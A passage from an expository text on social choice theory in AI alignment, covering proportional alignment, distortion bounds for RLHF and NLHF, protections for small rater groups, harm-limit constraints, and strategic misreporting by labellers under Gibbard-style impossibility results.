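Suppose 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that RLHF in its pure form trains a model to give the first answer every time. If two raters in a hundred switch to the second answer, the model always gives that one instead. In practice, companies usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which softens the effect. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix can beat in comparisons, has the same problem.

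Kim and colleagues propose two conditions. *Population-proportional alignment* divides the probability of each answer by the share of people who rank it first. This ratio must stay above some positive level for every answer, so no group's favourite can fall to zero probability. A ratio of 1 for all answers means exact proportionality. *Population-bounded manipulability* limits the probability that a group can secure for its favourite by misreporting its other preferences. The limit rises with the group's size and reaches 1 only for a group that includes everyone. Pure RLHF fails this condition too. In one of their examples, 45% of the raters raise their favourite's probability from 0 to 1 by falsely ranking its main rival last.

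Random dictatorship meets both conditions perfectly, but a company can't carry it out from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose that in one population, a third of raters rank three answers in the order ABC, a third BAC and a third CAB. In a second population, two thirds rank them ABC and one third CBA. The pairwise comparisons are identical in both populations, with A beating B, A beating C and B beating C by two to one. But A is the first choice of a third of the raters in the first population and two thirds in the second.

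The algorithm therefore uses an upper limit on the share of the population that ranks each answer first. These people prefer the answer in every comparison, so their share can't be larger than the answer's worst result against any rival. The algorithm finds this worst result for each answer and makes the answer's probability proportional to it. The table applies the algorithm to the three regions, assuming that everyone ranks the weather service second.

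| Project | Ranked first by | Worst result in any comparison | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| South's | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| Isle's | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Weather service | 0% | 40% | 29% |

Each region's project gets about 71% of its proportional share. The weather service gets the rest because, based on the comparisons alone, it could be the first choice of up to 40% of people. The missing information can reduce groups' shares much further. If all the comparisons are tied, no method can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of answers. With 20 answers, that is a tenth.

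A group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. It does best by still ranking its favourite first, and it can't push the other answers' worst results below their true shares of first choices, which add up to 1 − w. The bound is loose. For a group of 10% the limit is 55%, but in the table Isle could get at most 10%.

Many voting theorists think a good rule should always select the *Condorcet winner*, the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others in one-to-one comparisons. No rule can do this and also satisfy population-proportional alignment. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner gives the second answer a probability of zero. Kim and colleagues add an adjustable setting that moves their rule gradually from proportionality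 towards the majority's choice.

They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The first column below shows how often people preferred a method's chosen film to one picked at random. The second shows the lowest ratio of a film's chance of being chosen to the share of people who ranked it first.

| Method | Comparisons won | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
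| Proportional rule | 0.599 | 0.487 |

Under the proportional rule, every film had at least about half its proportional chance, but people liked the selected films less often. The results for language models were less clear. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on questions about favourite colours, and even the most proportional version gave the worst-served group only 9% of its share, while a standard training method gave that group almost nothing. When the groups differed in how expert they wanted answers to be, the rule scored 0.143 and the standard method scored 0.132.

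The measure of proportionality counts only first choices. A film that everybody ranked second would be allotted no showings, and a model that always selected it would score zero, however pleased people were with it. A low score can therefore mean either that a model ignores minorities or that it selects a good compromise.

### When one decision must bind everyone

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) addresses the choice between a lottery and a single outcome when an AI system writes a statement on behalf of people who disagree. A language model stands in for each participant, and a statement's utility for that person is the probability that their model would produce it. The method represents the possible statements as a tree that branches at each word or part of a word. It finds the lottery over complete statements with the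 highest Nash product, then writes the text step by step with matching probabilities. Blair and Larson proved that this lottery is in the core. In a small artificial test, no group could improve on the lottery, however polarised the participants were. Groups could improve on picking a statement at random or choosing the one with the highest total utility.

But when Blair and Larson wanted a single statement, they dropped proportionality and looked for the one that was best for the least satisfied participant. A lottery can treat everyone fairly before the draw and still produce a statement that only one side would sign. Their measure of utility is questionable in both cases, because people can endorse a statement they would never have written.

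A lottery is easiest to accept when the system makes many small decisions and people can live with every possible result. If the three regions drew lots each day for the use of their system, Isle could expect about ten days in every hundred, with about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting none. A rota would remove that risk. If the regions draw lots only once, Isle has a 90% chance of getting nothing, and North and South must accept a 10% chance that Isle decides everything.

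For a public model, a lottery over answers may suit questions of taste, though drawing on a user's known preferences can work better. It works badly for questions of fact. If 10% of people believe something false about a medicine, a model that followed random dictatorship would repeat it to one user in ten. Lotteries also fail for safety rules. If a model refused to help with a bomb nine times out of ten, a user could get help by asking repeatedly.

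Some decisions allow neither a lottery nor a division. If 51% of people want a dam and 49% don't, no outcome is proportional, so the best hope is a third option. When only one of the four projects can go ahead, the Nash product still selects the weather service, because every other project leaves two regions with nothing and so has a product of zero. If the weather service is not available, the remaining projects tie at zero and the rule can't rank them.

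The parties can then seek proportionality across several decisions, so that Isle gets its way in about one out of ten. This works only if the decisions matter about equally, since choosing the colour of the ferries would not make up for having its harbour flooded.

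## Protecting small constituencies

Proportional rules help a small constituency when the parties have something to divide, such as chances, money or places on a list. A company that trains one model on everybody's feedback usually pools the raters' comparisons instead, often without recording who made them, and a small group's strong preference can get lost.

### How pooling hides a strong preference

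Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Some users badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but most come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and the chatbot can give three answers.

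| Answer | Utility, high-income users | Utility, low-income users | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 9 | 9 | 9 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 8 | 100 | 26.4 | 20% |

The answer about the grant has by far the highest average utility but wins the fewest comparisons. RLHF first fits a score to every answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. The best-fitting scores predict the right total number of wins for each answer, and a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by how many comparisons they won. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this ranking is the Borda count when raters compare every pair equally often. The company then trains the chatbot towards the highest score, so the chatbot gives essay advice.

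The raters' comparisons don't record the utility of 100. If the grant were worth only 12 to low-income students, every rater would make the same choices, but essay advice really would have the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

The Borda count sometimes picks a minority's favourite over the answer that a majority prefers. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order ABC and 40% rank them BCA. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so the Borda count picks B. The smaller group gets its favourite because it ranks A last.

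### How much utility pooling can lose

Real raters are less consistent than these students, especially when two answers are about equally good, so how often they waver is some evidence of how strongly they feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much average utility a training method can still lose. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the trained model achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably raters choose what they prefer. If raters pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

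When each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.34 for β = 4.6. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. RLHF has a higher worst case, which can reach at most the square of that number, or about 5.5, if the company lets the model move as far as it likes from its starting point.

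The proof depends on a small group with a strong preference. Suppose 19% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the other answers. Raters in the small group choose A 99% of the time, while the rest choose against it only 61% of the time. Answer A then wins half its comparisons, and so does every other answer, so no method can tell them apart. If there are many answers, the model will almost never give A. The 19% then get almost nothing, and average utility is about 0.08, when always giving A would make it 0.19.

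Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when training uses the usual penalty for moving far from the starting point. The following numbers, again for β = 4.6, show how this happens.

| Answer | Utility for 95% of people | Utility for the other 5% | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
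| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

If raters compare A and B almost entirely with C, B scores slightly higher than A. If the starting model also almost never gives C, the penalty keeps it from learning to, and the trained model gives B. This time 5% of people get their favourite answer and 95% get nothing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey of the field, lists both dissatisfied majorities and erased minorities among the expected effects of RLHF.

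Gölz and colleagues constructed these worst cases to find the limits of each method, so the cases do not show how much utility a typical chatbot loses. Average utility is also a weak test of whether a small constituency is protected, because a model could have a distortion of 1 and still give Isle nothing.

### Different answers for different people

Some of these conflicts disappear if the system can treat people differently. A chatbot that told low-income students about the grant and gave everyone else essay advice would produce an average utility of 28, more than any single answer could.

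Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee for Nash learning to every group on a list that the company draws up in advance. This is difficult because groups overlap, and a user who is a low-income student, a parent and a veteran can receive only one answer. Training separately for each combination of ten groups could require 1,024 models. Their method instead keeps a lottery over answers for each group, mixes the lotteries of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's one comparison. Adding groups to the list requires little extra data, but for the same accuracy, a group with 1% of the users needs a total sample ten times as large as a group with 10%.

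In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93% of the utility that the best single lottery for it would have given, up from 78%. But a coffee affects only the person who drinks it, while North, South and Isle would have to share the same dam. A company can also tailor answers only to groups it knows about and can recognise.

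### What each protection costs

When one decision must serve everyone, builders can protect a small constituency in several ways. Suppose North, South and Isle divide their 100 units of effort 50, 40 and 10, and the builders want to maximize total utility weighted by population.

| Protection | North | South | Isle | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Every region gets at least 10 units | 80 | 10 | 10 | 52 |
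| No region loses more than 5 units | 60 | 35 | 5 | 47 |
| Any region can veto a change | 50 | 40 | 10 | 43 |
| Maximise the lowest utility | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Seven times the weight for Isle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Of the protections here, a guaranteed minimum takes the least from the other parties. It takes 20 units, all from North. But the builders have to choose the level, and they can promise too much, because three minimums of 35 units add up to more than there is.

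A limit on harm protects what a party already has. This suits Isle if Isle has a working harbour to lose, but it would not help a region that currently gets no effort.

A veto goes further and freezes the current division of units, because any change takes units from some region. The weather service that gave each region a utility of 75 would still pass, since all three would gain, but a region that expects to gain could use its veto to hold out for more. Builders can reduce these problems by limiting the veto to certain matters, so that Isle alone decides what happens to its harbour. These rights can still conflict. If South has the same right over its river, and damming the river would silt up the harbour, the system can't fully honour both.

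Extra weight is the least predictable protection when every unit is worth the same. Multiplying Isle's weight by five changes nothing, but multiplying it by seven gives Isle every unit. Extra weight works more smoothly when each additional unit is worth less than the one before. If utility equals the square root of the units, tripling Isle's weight raises its share from 2 units to 17 and lowers North's from 78 to 67.

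### Who is worst off?

Maximising the lowest utility can let one group dictate the allocation, even though it looks generous to everyone in the table. Suppose a unit of effort produces only a hundredth as much utility in Isle as elsewhere. The rule then gives Isle 98 units and the other two regions one each, which leaves all three with a utility of about 1. The same would happen if Isle's people were very hard to please. Siththaranjan and colleagues want training to notice the students who need the grant, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

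The result also depends on what "worst off" means. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares several definitions that researchers use when they train models to be fair to groups. These definitions give completely different divisions when applied to the hard-to-please Isle.

| The rule protects the region with | North | South | Isle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest utility | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| The largest shortfall from its best outcome | 50 | 50 | 0 |
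| The smallest fraction of its possible gain | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Isle gets nothing under the second definition because it can lose at most one point of utility, while North and South can each lose 100. The last definition, like the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, ignores the scale of each region's utility. It prevents Isle from dictating the outcome, but it also ignores real differences in need.

A guaranteed minimum limits what a demanding group can claim, but it can still oblige the system to do harm if the group's wishes are harmful. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a minimum standard for the system's conduct instead of for anyone's utility. They want builders to train systems to be competent and to accommodate different values, but only within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If a group believed something false about a medicine, the model could explain the matter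 in the group's own language and style but could not repeat the error. These limits also protect small constituencies from a majority's misconceptions. Lawfulness protects them less reliably, because a majority can pass laws against a minority. Kazeev and Phan accept that some laws are unjust, and they defend predictable, impartial rules rather than every statute.

### Training for the worst-off group

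*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that corrections after deployment leave the cause in place, and that training should keep each group's preferences separate. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues had already tried this in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their method alternates between sorting raters into groups and fitting a separate scoring model to each group. It then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off.

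Chakraborty and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to continue film reviews. Most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive text without regard to length, while their own method served the minority better. They also proved that a single scoring model must fall short for a group by at least a certain amount, which rises as the group's share of the feedback falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

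But a group's scoring model is less accurate when there is little data from that group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the worst-off group is also small, because it relies on a poor estimate of what that group wants. Their alternative assumes that all groups care about the same few traits in different proportions. It learns the traits from everyone's comparisons and needs the small group's data only to learn how much that group values each trait. In a film review task, the minority wanted positive, concise text, while the majority cared only about concision. In a school maths task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the minority also wanted patient, step-by-step explanations and the majority wanted brief ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

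| Minority's share of raters | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained with the groups' true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so both methods left the minority well short of what was possible. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. Once the minority reached 15% in the maths task, training on its own data worked better. The exact crossover point means little, because the MaxMin scores for maths vary erratically, with a group of 1% doing better than one of 5%. Mukherjee and colleagues also designed the groups to have traits in common, and a minority that shares no trait with the majority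 would gain nothing from the majority's data.

Sometimes a company does not know which raters belong together. For such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues predict a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when raters disagree, and judge the answer by the bottom of its range. They tested this on feedback from raters who had judged answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary scoring model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The cautious version did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was only two percentage points lower, at 66.2%. The method is similar to the worst-off rule but does not require named groups. It has the same weakness, because anyone who strongly objects to an answer can block it.

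### Listening to some people more

Builders can also help a poorly understood group by collecting more feedback from it. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a company that can afford to ask people about only some comparisons and has an AI model guess the rest from their profiles. The guesses are better for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues measure how accurately the training data represent each person on a scale from 0 to 1, and spend the budget one question at a time. Each question goes where this product is roughly largest:

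(expected reduction in error) × (person's weight) × (person's current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The company chooses ρ, which can be at most 1. At 1, current accuracy makes no difference to a person's priority. The main test of a fairer setting used a ρ of −5, which gives someone with an accuracy of 0.7 about 2.5 times the priority of someone at 0.9 for the same reduction in error. As ρ falls further, the method approaches the worst-off rule. The company can also use the weights to favour a chosen group for its own reasons. The same test gave double weight to a randomly chosen 10% of people.

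With these settings, using real labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between a model trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on real labels. The gap is in how well the models predicted people's preferences. The "real" labels were synthetic answers from invented characters, so the result is better evidence about how to allocate a budget than about how well the method would represent actual minorities.

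Ding and colleagues also prove that spending a budget to maximise average accuracy can leave a group below a minimum the company could have met. If a set of minimums for separate groups is achievable together, some choice of weights will always meet it. However, collecting more data about a group does not give it more weight in the final decision. Even with perfect information about what Isle wants, a weighted sum could still give all 100 units to North.

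### Harm limits as constraints

The effect of a training method on each person is hard to calculate from a model's internal settings. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by describing each option as a list of features and assuming that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. The model's effect on everyone then depends on a single list of numbers, its *impact*, which records how much more or less of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would.

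Suppose a system allocates kidneys. In half its decisions, one patient would gain ten more years of life than the other but has waited four years less. In the other half, the patients have waited equally long and one would gain one more year of life. If the system always chooses the patient who would gain more, it adds an average of 2.75 more years of life per decision than tossing a coin would, but the patients it chooses have waited an average of one year less. Its impact is (2.75, −1). Ann values a year of life and a year of waiting equally, so her welfare is 2.75 − 1 = 1.75. Bob values a year of waiting three times as much as a year of life, so his welfare is 2.75 − 3 = −0.25, and he would have preferred the coin.

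Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the same few numbers, so "Bob must not do worse than a coin toss" becomes a simple inequality:

(years of life) + 3 × (years of waiting) ≥ 0

Because the achievable impacts form a convex set with flat sides, builders can use linear programming, a standard and fast technique, to find the best impact that satisfies all such inequalities. They can then find a model that has this impact, or comes as close to it as they like. In the example, they only have to change how often the kidney goes to the patient who would gain ten more years.

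| Rule | Chance for the patient who would gain ten more years | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 1.75 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| Nobody does worse than a coin toss | 75% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximise the lowest welfare | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

To protect Bob, Ann loses 0.75 so that he can gain 0.25. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a limit on harm works like extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here Bob's weight would have to triple. But with his weight tripled, every chance from 0 to 100% gives the same weighted sum, so only the limit determines the choice of 75%. Builders who can say how much harm is too much can therefore set a limit instead of guessing a weight.

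The same method covers vetoes and several compromises. If the builders require that nobody do worse than under the current system, every person has a veto over change. They can soften this by assuming that people care enough about others to accept a loss when the average gain is large enough. Bob would accept the outcome with the highest total if he gave a quarter of the weight to average welfare and the rest to his own. The builders can also limit how much everyone else may lose to accommodate one person, which would restrain a group that is very hard to please. That limit can make it impossible to protect Bob, who cannot get back to zero if Ann may lose no more than 0.5.

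Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to real people's choices about who should receive a kidney, which organisations should receive donated food, which of two chatbot answers is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem. For the chatbot answers, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 people in terms of 15 features. Maximising total welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of these people worse off than a coin toss would have. Limits on harm removed these losses but lowered average welfare, which fell further as the limits became stricter. Most of this fall came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences.

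They also measured how much total welfare random dictatorship gives up in exchange for its proportional shares. The table includes how well their estimates of people's utilities predicted choices not used to make those estimates.

| Decision | Average majority margin | Total welfare lost by random dictatorship | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
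| Donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss was smaller where larger majorities agreed. In theory the loss has no upper limit, because a lottery usually selects the majority's choice even if the majority's preference is weak and a few people have an overwhelming preference against it. None of the four sets of choices had that pattern.

One of their proofs shows that when a model chooses between two options with the probabilities it learned from pooled comparisons, its average effect on everyone is the same as if it had picked a rater at random for each question and followed that rater's choice. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot choosing between the grant and essay advice would still mention the grant 20% of the time. The grant disappears only if the company then trains the chatbot to always give the highest-scoring answer.

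A limit on harm protects people only to the extent that the builders estimate their utility accurately. For trolley problems, the estimates predicted 60% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. More complicated utility functions did no better, because each person had answered too few questions. With estimates this inaccurate, a system could appear to satisfy every limit and still leave many people worse off than a coin toss would. A coin toss is also a low standard for decisions about who lives, and a builder who chooses a different baseline will protect different people.

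## Strategic manipulation

A limit on harm protects Bob only if the builders know how he values years of life against years of waiting, and Bob may do better by giving them a false answer. Every rule for weighting parties has some form of this weakness, because each relies on facts that the parties can misstate or change.

A party can gain influence in four main ways that the builders did not intend. It can exaggerate its preferences, for example by describing a mild dislike as a disaster. It can overstate its outside option to get better terms. If weights depend on the number of parties or members, it can split into several parties or copy its members. Finally, it can acquire real power, such as weapons or data centres, to earn a larger weight. This last method involves no lie, but it can leave every party worse off.

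### Exaggerated preferences

Suppose the three regions can again fund the weather service, which is worth 0.75 per unit to each of them. If they report honestly, then with population weights the weighted sum and the Nash product both give the service all 100 units. But North could pretend that the service is worthless to it. Under the weighted sum, the service's score then falls from 75 to 30, so all 100 units go to North's own project, which scores 60. The Nash product instead puts 60 units into North's project and 40 into the service, which still benefits North.

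| Reports and rule | North | South | Isle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, either rule | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| North lies, weighted sum | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| North lies, Nash product | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| All three lie, Nash product | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Each of the other regions can also gain under the Nash product if it is the only one to lie. South could get 80 by understating the service's value, and Isle could get 77.5 by calling it worthless. But if all three call it worthless, nobody funds it and everyone loses.

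Parties can also lie about their attitude to risk. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, Nash's rule gave a country a third of the maximum tariff if it was risk-averse and half if it was risk-neutral. A risk-averse country therefore gets a better deal by pretending to be risk-neutral.

Critch's bet-settling machine gives parties a reason to misreport their beliefs, unless they already know each other's beliefs, as Critch assumes. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red but claims to be only 50% sure. If the robot sees red, it still gives her the whole cake, because Bob thought red so unlikely. If it sees green, her weight falls only to 36%, so the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. Alice's expected utility is now 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than the 20 he would get if the robot always split the cake.

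### Gibbard's theorems

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem states that if a voting rule leaves nothing to chance, always selects a single option, and allows at least three options to win, then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences or one voter is a dictator who always gets their first choice. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, note that the theorem also holds for rules that ask voters for numerical scores. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

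Lotteries allow only a few more kinds of strategyproof rules. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives two examples. Officials could draw one ballot at random and choose the option it ranks first, which is called random dictatorship. Or they could draw two options at random and let the majority decide between them. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery based on ranked ballots is a mixture of schemes that either let only one person affect the result or restrict it to a fixed pair of options.

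If the rule must also never select an option that everyone ranks below another, only lotteries over dictators remain. Requiring the lottery itself to be Pareto optimal before the draw leaves only an outright dictatorship. A draw between dictators can fail this stricter condition, since all three regions prefer the weather service to a draw between their own projects. Gibbard considered all these schemes grossly defective and concluded that preventing manipulation requires giving up too much.

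Voters can't gain by lying under random dictatorship, because a ballot has no effect unless officials draw it, and then it decides everything. A northerner who ranked something else above North's project would only risk getting something worse. Wojtowicz and colleagues stress that the builders must fix each person's chance of being drawn before they see the ballots. Kim and colleagues' proportional rule for comparisons protects less against lying, since it only limits what a group can gain from it.

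Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen studied how well a voting rule can perform if it is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by lying. They scaled everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and measured the share of the highest possible total utility that a rule guarantees in the worst case. For three options and many voters, random dictatorship guarantees about half. The best strategyproof rule based on rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1%, and one that also uses scores guarantees more than 66%. They also proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee 94% in general.

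Random dictatorship does much worse when there are many options, because its guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of options. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improved on this with a rule that picks from all the options at random three quarters of the time. Otherwise, it draws a voter and picks at random from that voter's √m favourites, which gives widely liked second choices a chance. Its guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(3/4). *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) improved the rate to 1/m^(2/3), which no rule based on rankings can beat. For a thousand options, leaving out constant factors, the three guarantees are 1/1,000, 1/178 and 1/100.

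### One dishonest labeller

Raters who understand how a company combines their answers have similar incentives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that collecting feedback therefore involves designing incentives as well as gathering data. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked out how much harm strategic raters can do. In their model, each rater compares a fixed set of answers, and the utility a rater gets from an answer is a weighted sum of its features. A dishonest rater judges the answers as someone with different preferences would.

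One of their examples has two labellers and two possible answers. To illustrate, suppose answer A has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of warmth, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The first labeller values only detail and the second only warmth. A has the higher total utility, 1 against 0.75. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5. The model then gives B, which raises the first labeller's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

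The same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for whoever is worst off. Suppose the second labeller values detail and warmth at half a point each. If both labellers report honestly, the method picks A, which gives each of them 0.5. The lie makes the first labeller look worst off under A, so the method picks B instead.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single dishonest labeller can ruin the result for everyone else. They study a method that estimates each labeller's preferences separately and maximises the total, with some allowance for error. Suppose 100 labellers each get a utility of about 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, while one more gets 0 from A and 0.01 from B. That labeller pretends to care enormously about a trait of B that nobody values. If the pretended preference slightly outweighs the other 100 labellers' preferences combined, the model gives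 B, and total utility falls from about 100 to 0.01.

A labeller can fake such a strong preference by answering consistently, because the method infers strength from consistency. The example also requires a method that lets one person's preferences count 100 times as much as anyone else's. Putting all labellers on the same scale would stop this attack, but North's lie about the weather service works even when every region's utilities run from 0 to 100.

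### The 1/k limit

Kleine Buening and colleagues then find that, in the worst case, a strategyproof training method achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible welfare, where k is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, the limit is 10%, and more data does not raise it.

The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. Suppose each of k labellers gets a utility of 1 from their favourite answer, almost 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. If the training method is strategyproof and deterministic, so is the voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the method must then either always choose one labeller's favourite or choose between only two answers. In the first case, that labeller's favourite may be almost worthless to everyone else, while that labeller's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The total utility is then about 1, when the second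 choice would have given about k. In the second case, the labellers may all want an answer that the method can never choose.

Random dictatorship reaches this limit if no answer gives anyone a negative utility. Each labeller has a 1/k chance of being drawn and then gets their favourite answer, which is at least as good for them as the answer with the highest total. Therefore

expected total utility ≥ (1/k) × (sum of each labeller's highest utility) ≥ (1/k) × (highest possible total)

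If a company insists on strategyproofness and cares only about this worst-case guarantee, no method that the theorem covers is better than drawing a name. But Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if answers can harm people, the loss has no upper limit, so the guarantee disappears.

The proof is weaker when extended to methods that use chance. It assumes that any such strategyproof method must mix dictatorships with choices between two fixed answers, but a strategyproof method could also draw a labeller at random and toss a coin between that person's top two answers. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, everyone has the same second choice, so this method would achieve about half the best possible welfare. A harder example repairs the argument for rankings by placing the shared compromise lower on everyone's list, below answers that only one labeller likes, where the method rarely selects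 it.

However, Gibbard's theorem about lotteries covers only ranked ballots, and a training method can also respond to how strongly people seem to feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe finding all the strategyproof rules that use this extra information as a long-standing open problem, so one of them might beat 1/k. The 1/k limit is also much lower than what can be guaranteed when there are few answers. With three answers and a thousand labellers, 1/k is 0.1%, but random dictatorship still guarantees about half.

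### A median instead of a sum

To avoid the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions about what the model can do. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, first estimates how much each labeller values each feature by finding the values that best fit that labeller's comparisons (the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs). It then takes the median estimate for each feature.

Suppose five labellers value brevity at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the last labeller claims a value of 300, the average jumps to 60, but the median stays at 1. The first labeller, who dislikes brevity most, could move the median only by claiming a value above 1, which would raise the median when they want it lower. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers a range of plausible medians and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable of them.

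The method assumes that a model can vary each feature independently. The decision about brevity is then a choice between more and less, and a choice between two options can be strategyproof. But features are often linked, and a more detailed answer, for example, is usually longer. When features are linked, a labeller may again gain by lying about one to change another.

Under these assumptions, the most that a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

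κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons reveal less about what the model might do. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit. Some incentive to lie remains because errors in the estimates can reverse the apparent direction of a preference. A labeller who likes brevity may exaggerate to prevent this, but has no reason to claim to dislike it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such exaggeration does not weaken their guarantee about welfare.

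That guarantee limits the average loss of welfare to roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), again with a factor that depends on how informative the comparisons are. With ten times as many labellers, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. Few companies could collect that much feedback from each person.

The first term is a bigger problem for small constituencies. The proof treats the median of many labellers as close to their average, which is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the middle but not if a few people feel strongly. Using the median stops strategic labellers from exaggerating because it doesn't reflect how strongly any labeller feels, including the honest ones. In the Pell Grant example, hearing about the grant instead of essay advice leaves each high-income user 2 points worse off and each low-income user 90 points better off.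 The average effect is a gain of 16.4 points, but the median is a loss of 2, so a median rule would leave the grant out.

### Paying for influence

Payments can give parties a reason to report their preferences honestly while still taking into account how strong those preferences are. In a *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, each party states how much money each option is worth to it, and the system chooses the option with the highest total. Each party then pays an amount equal to the loss its participation causes the others.

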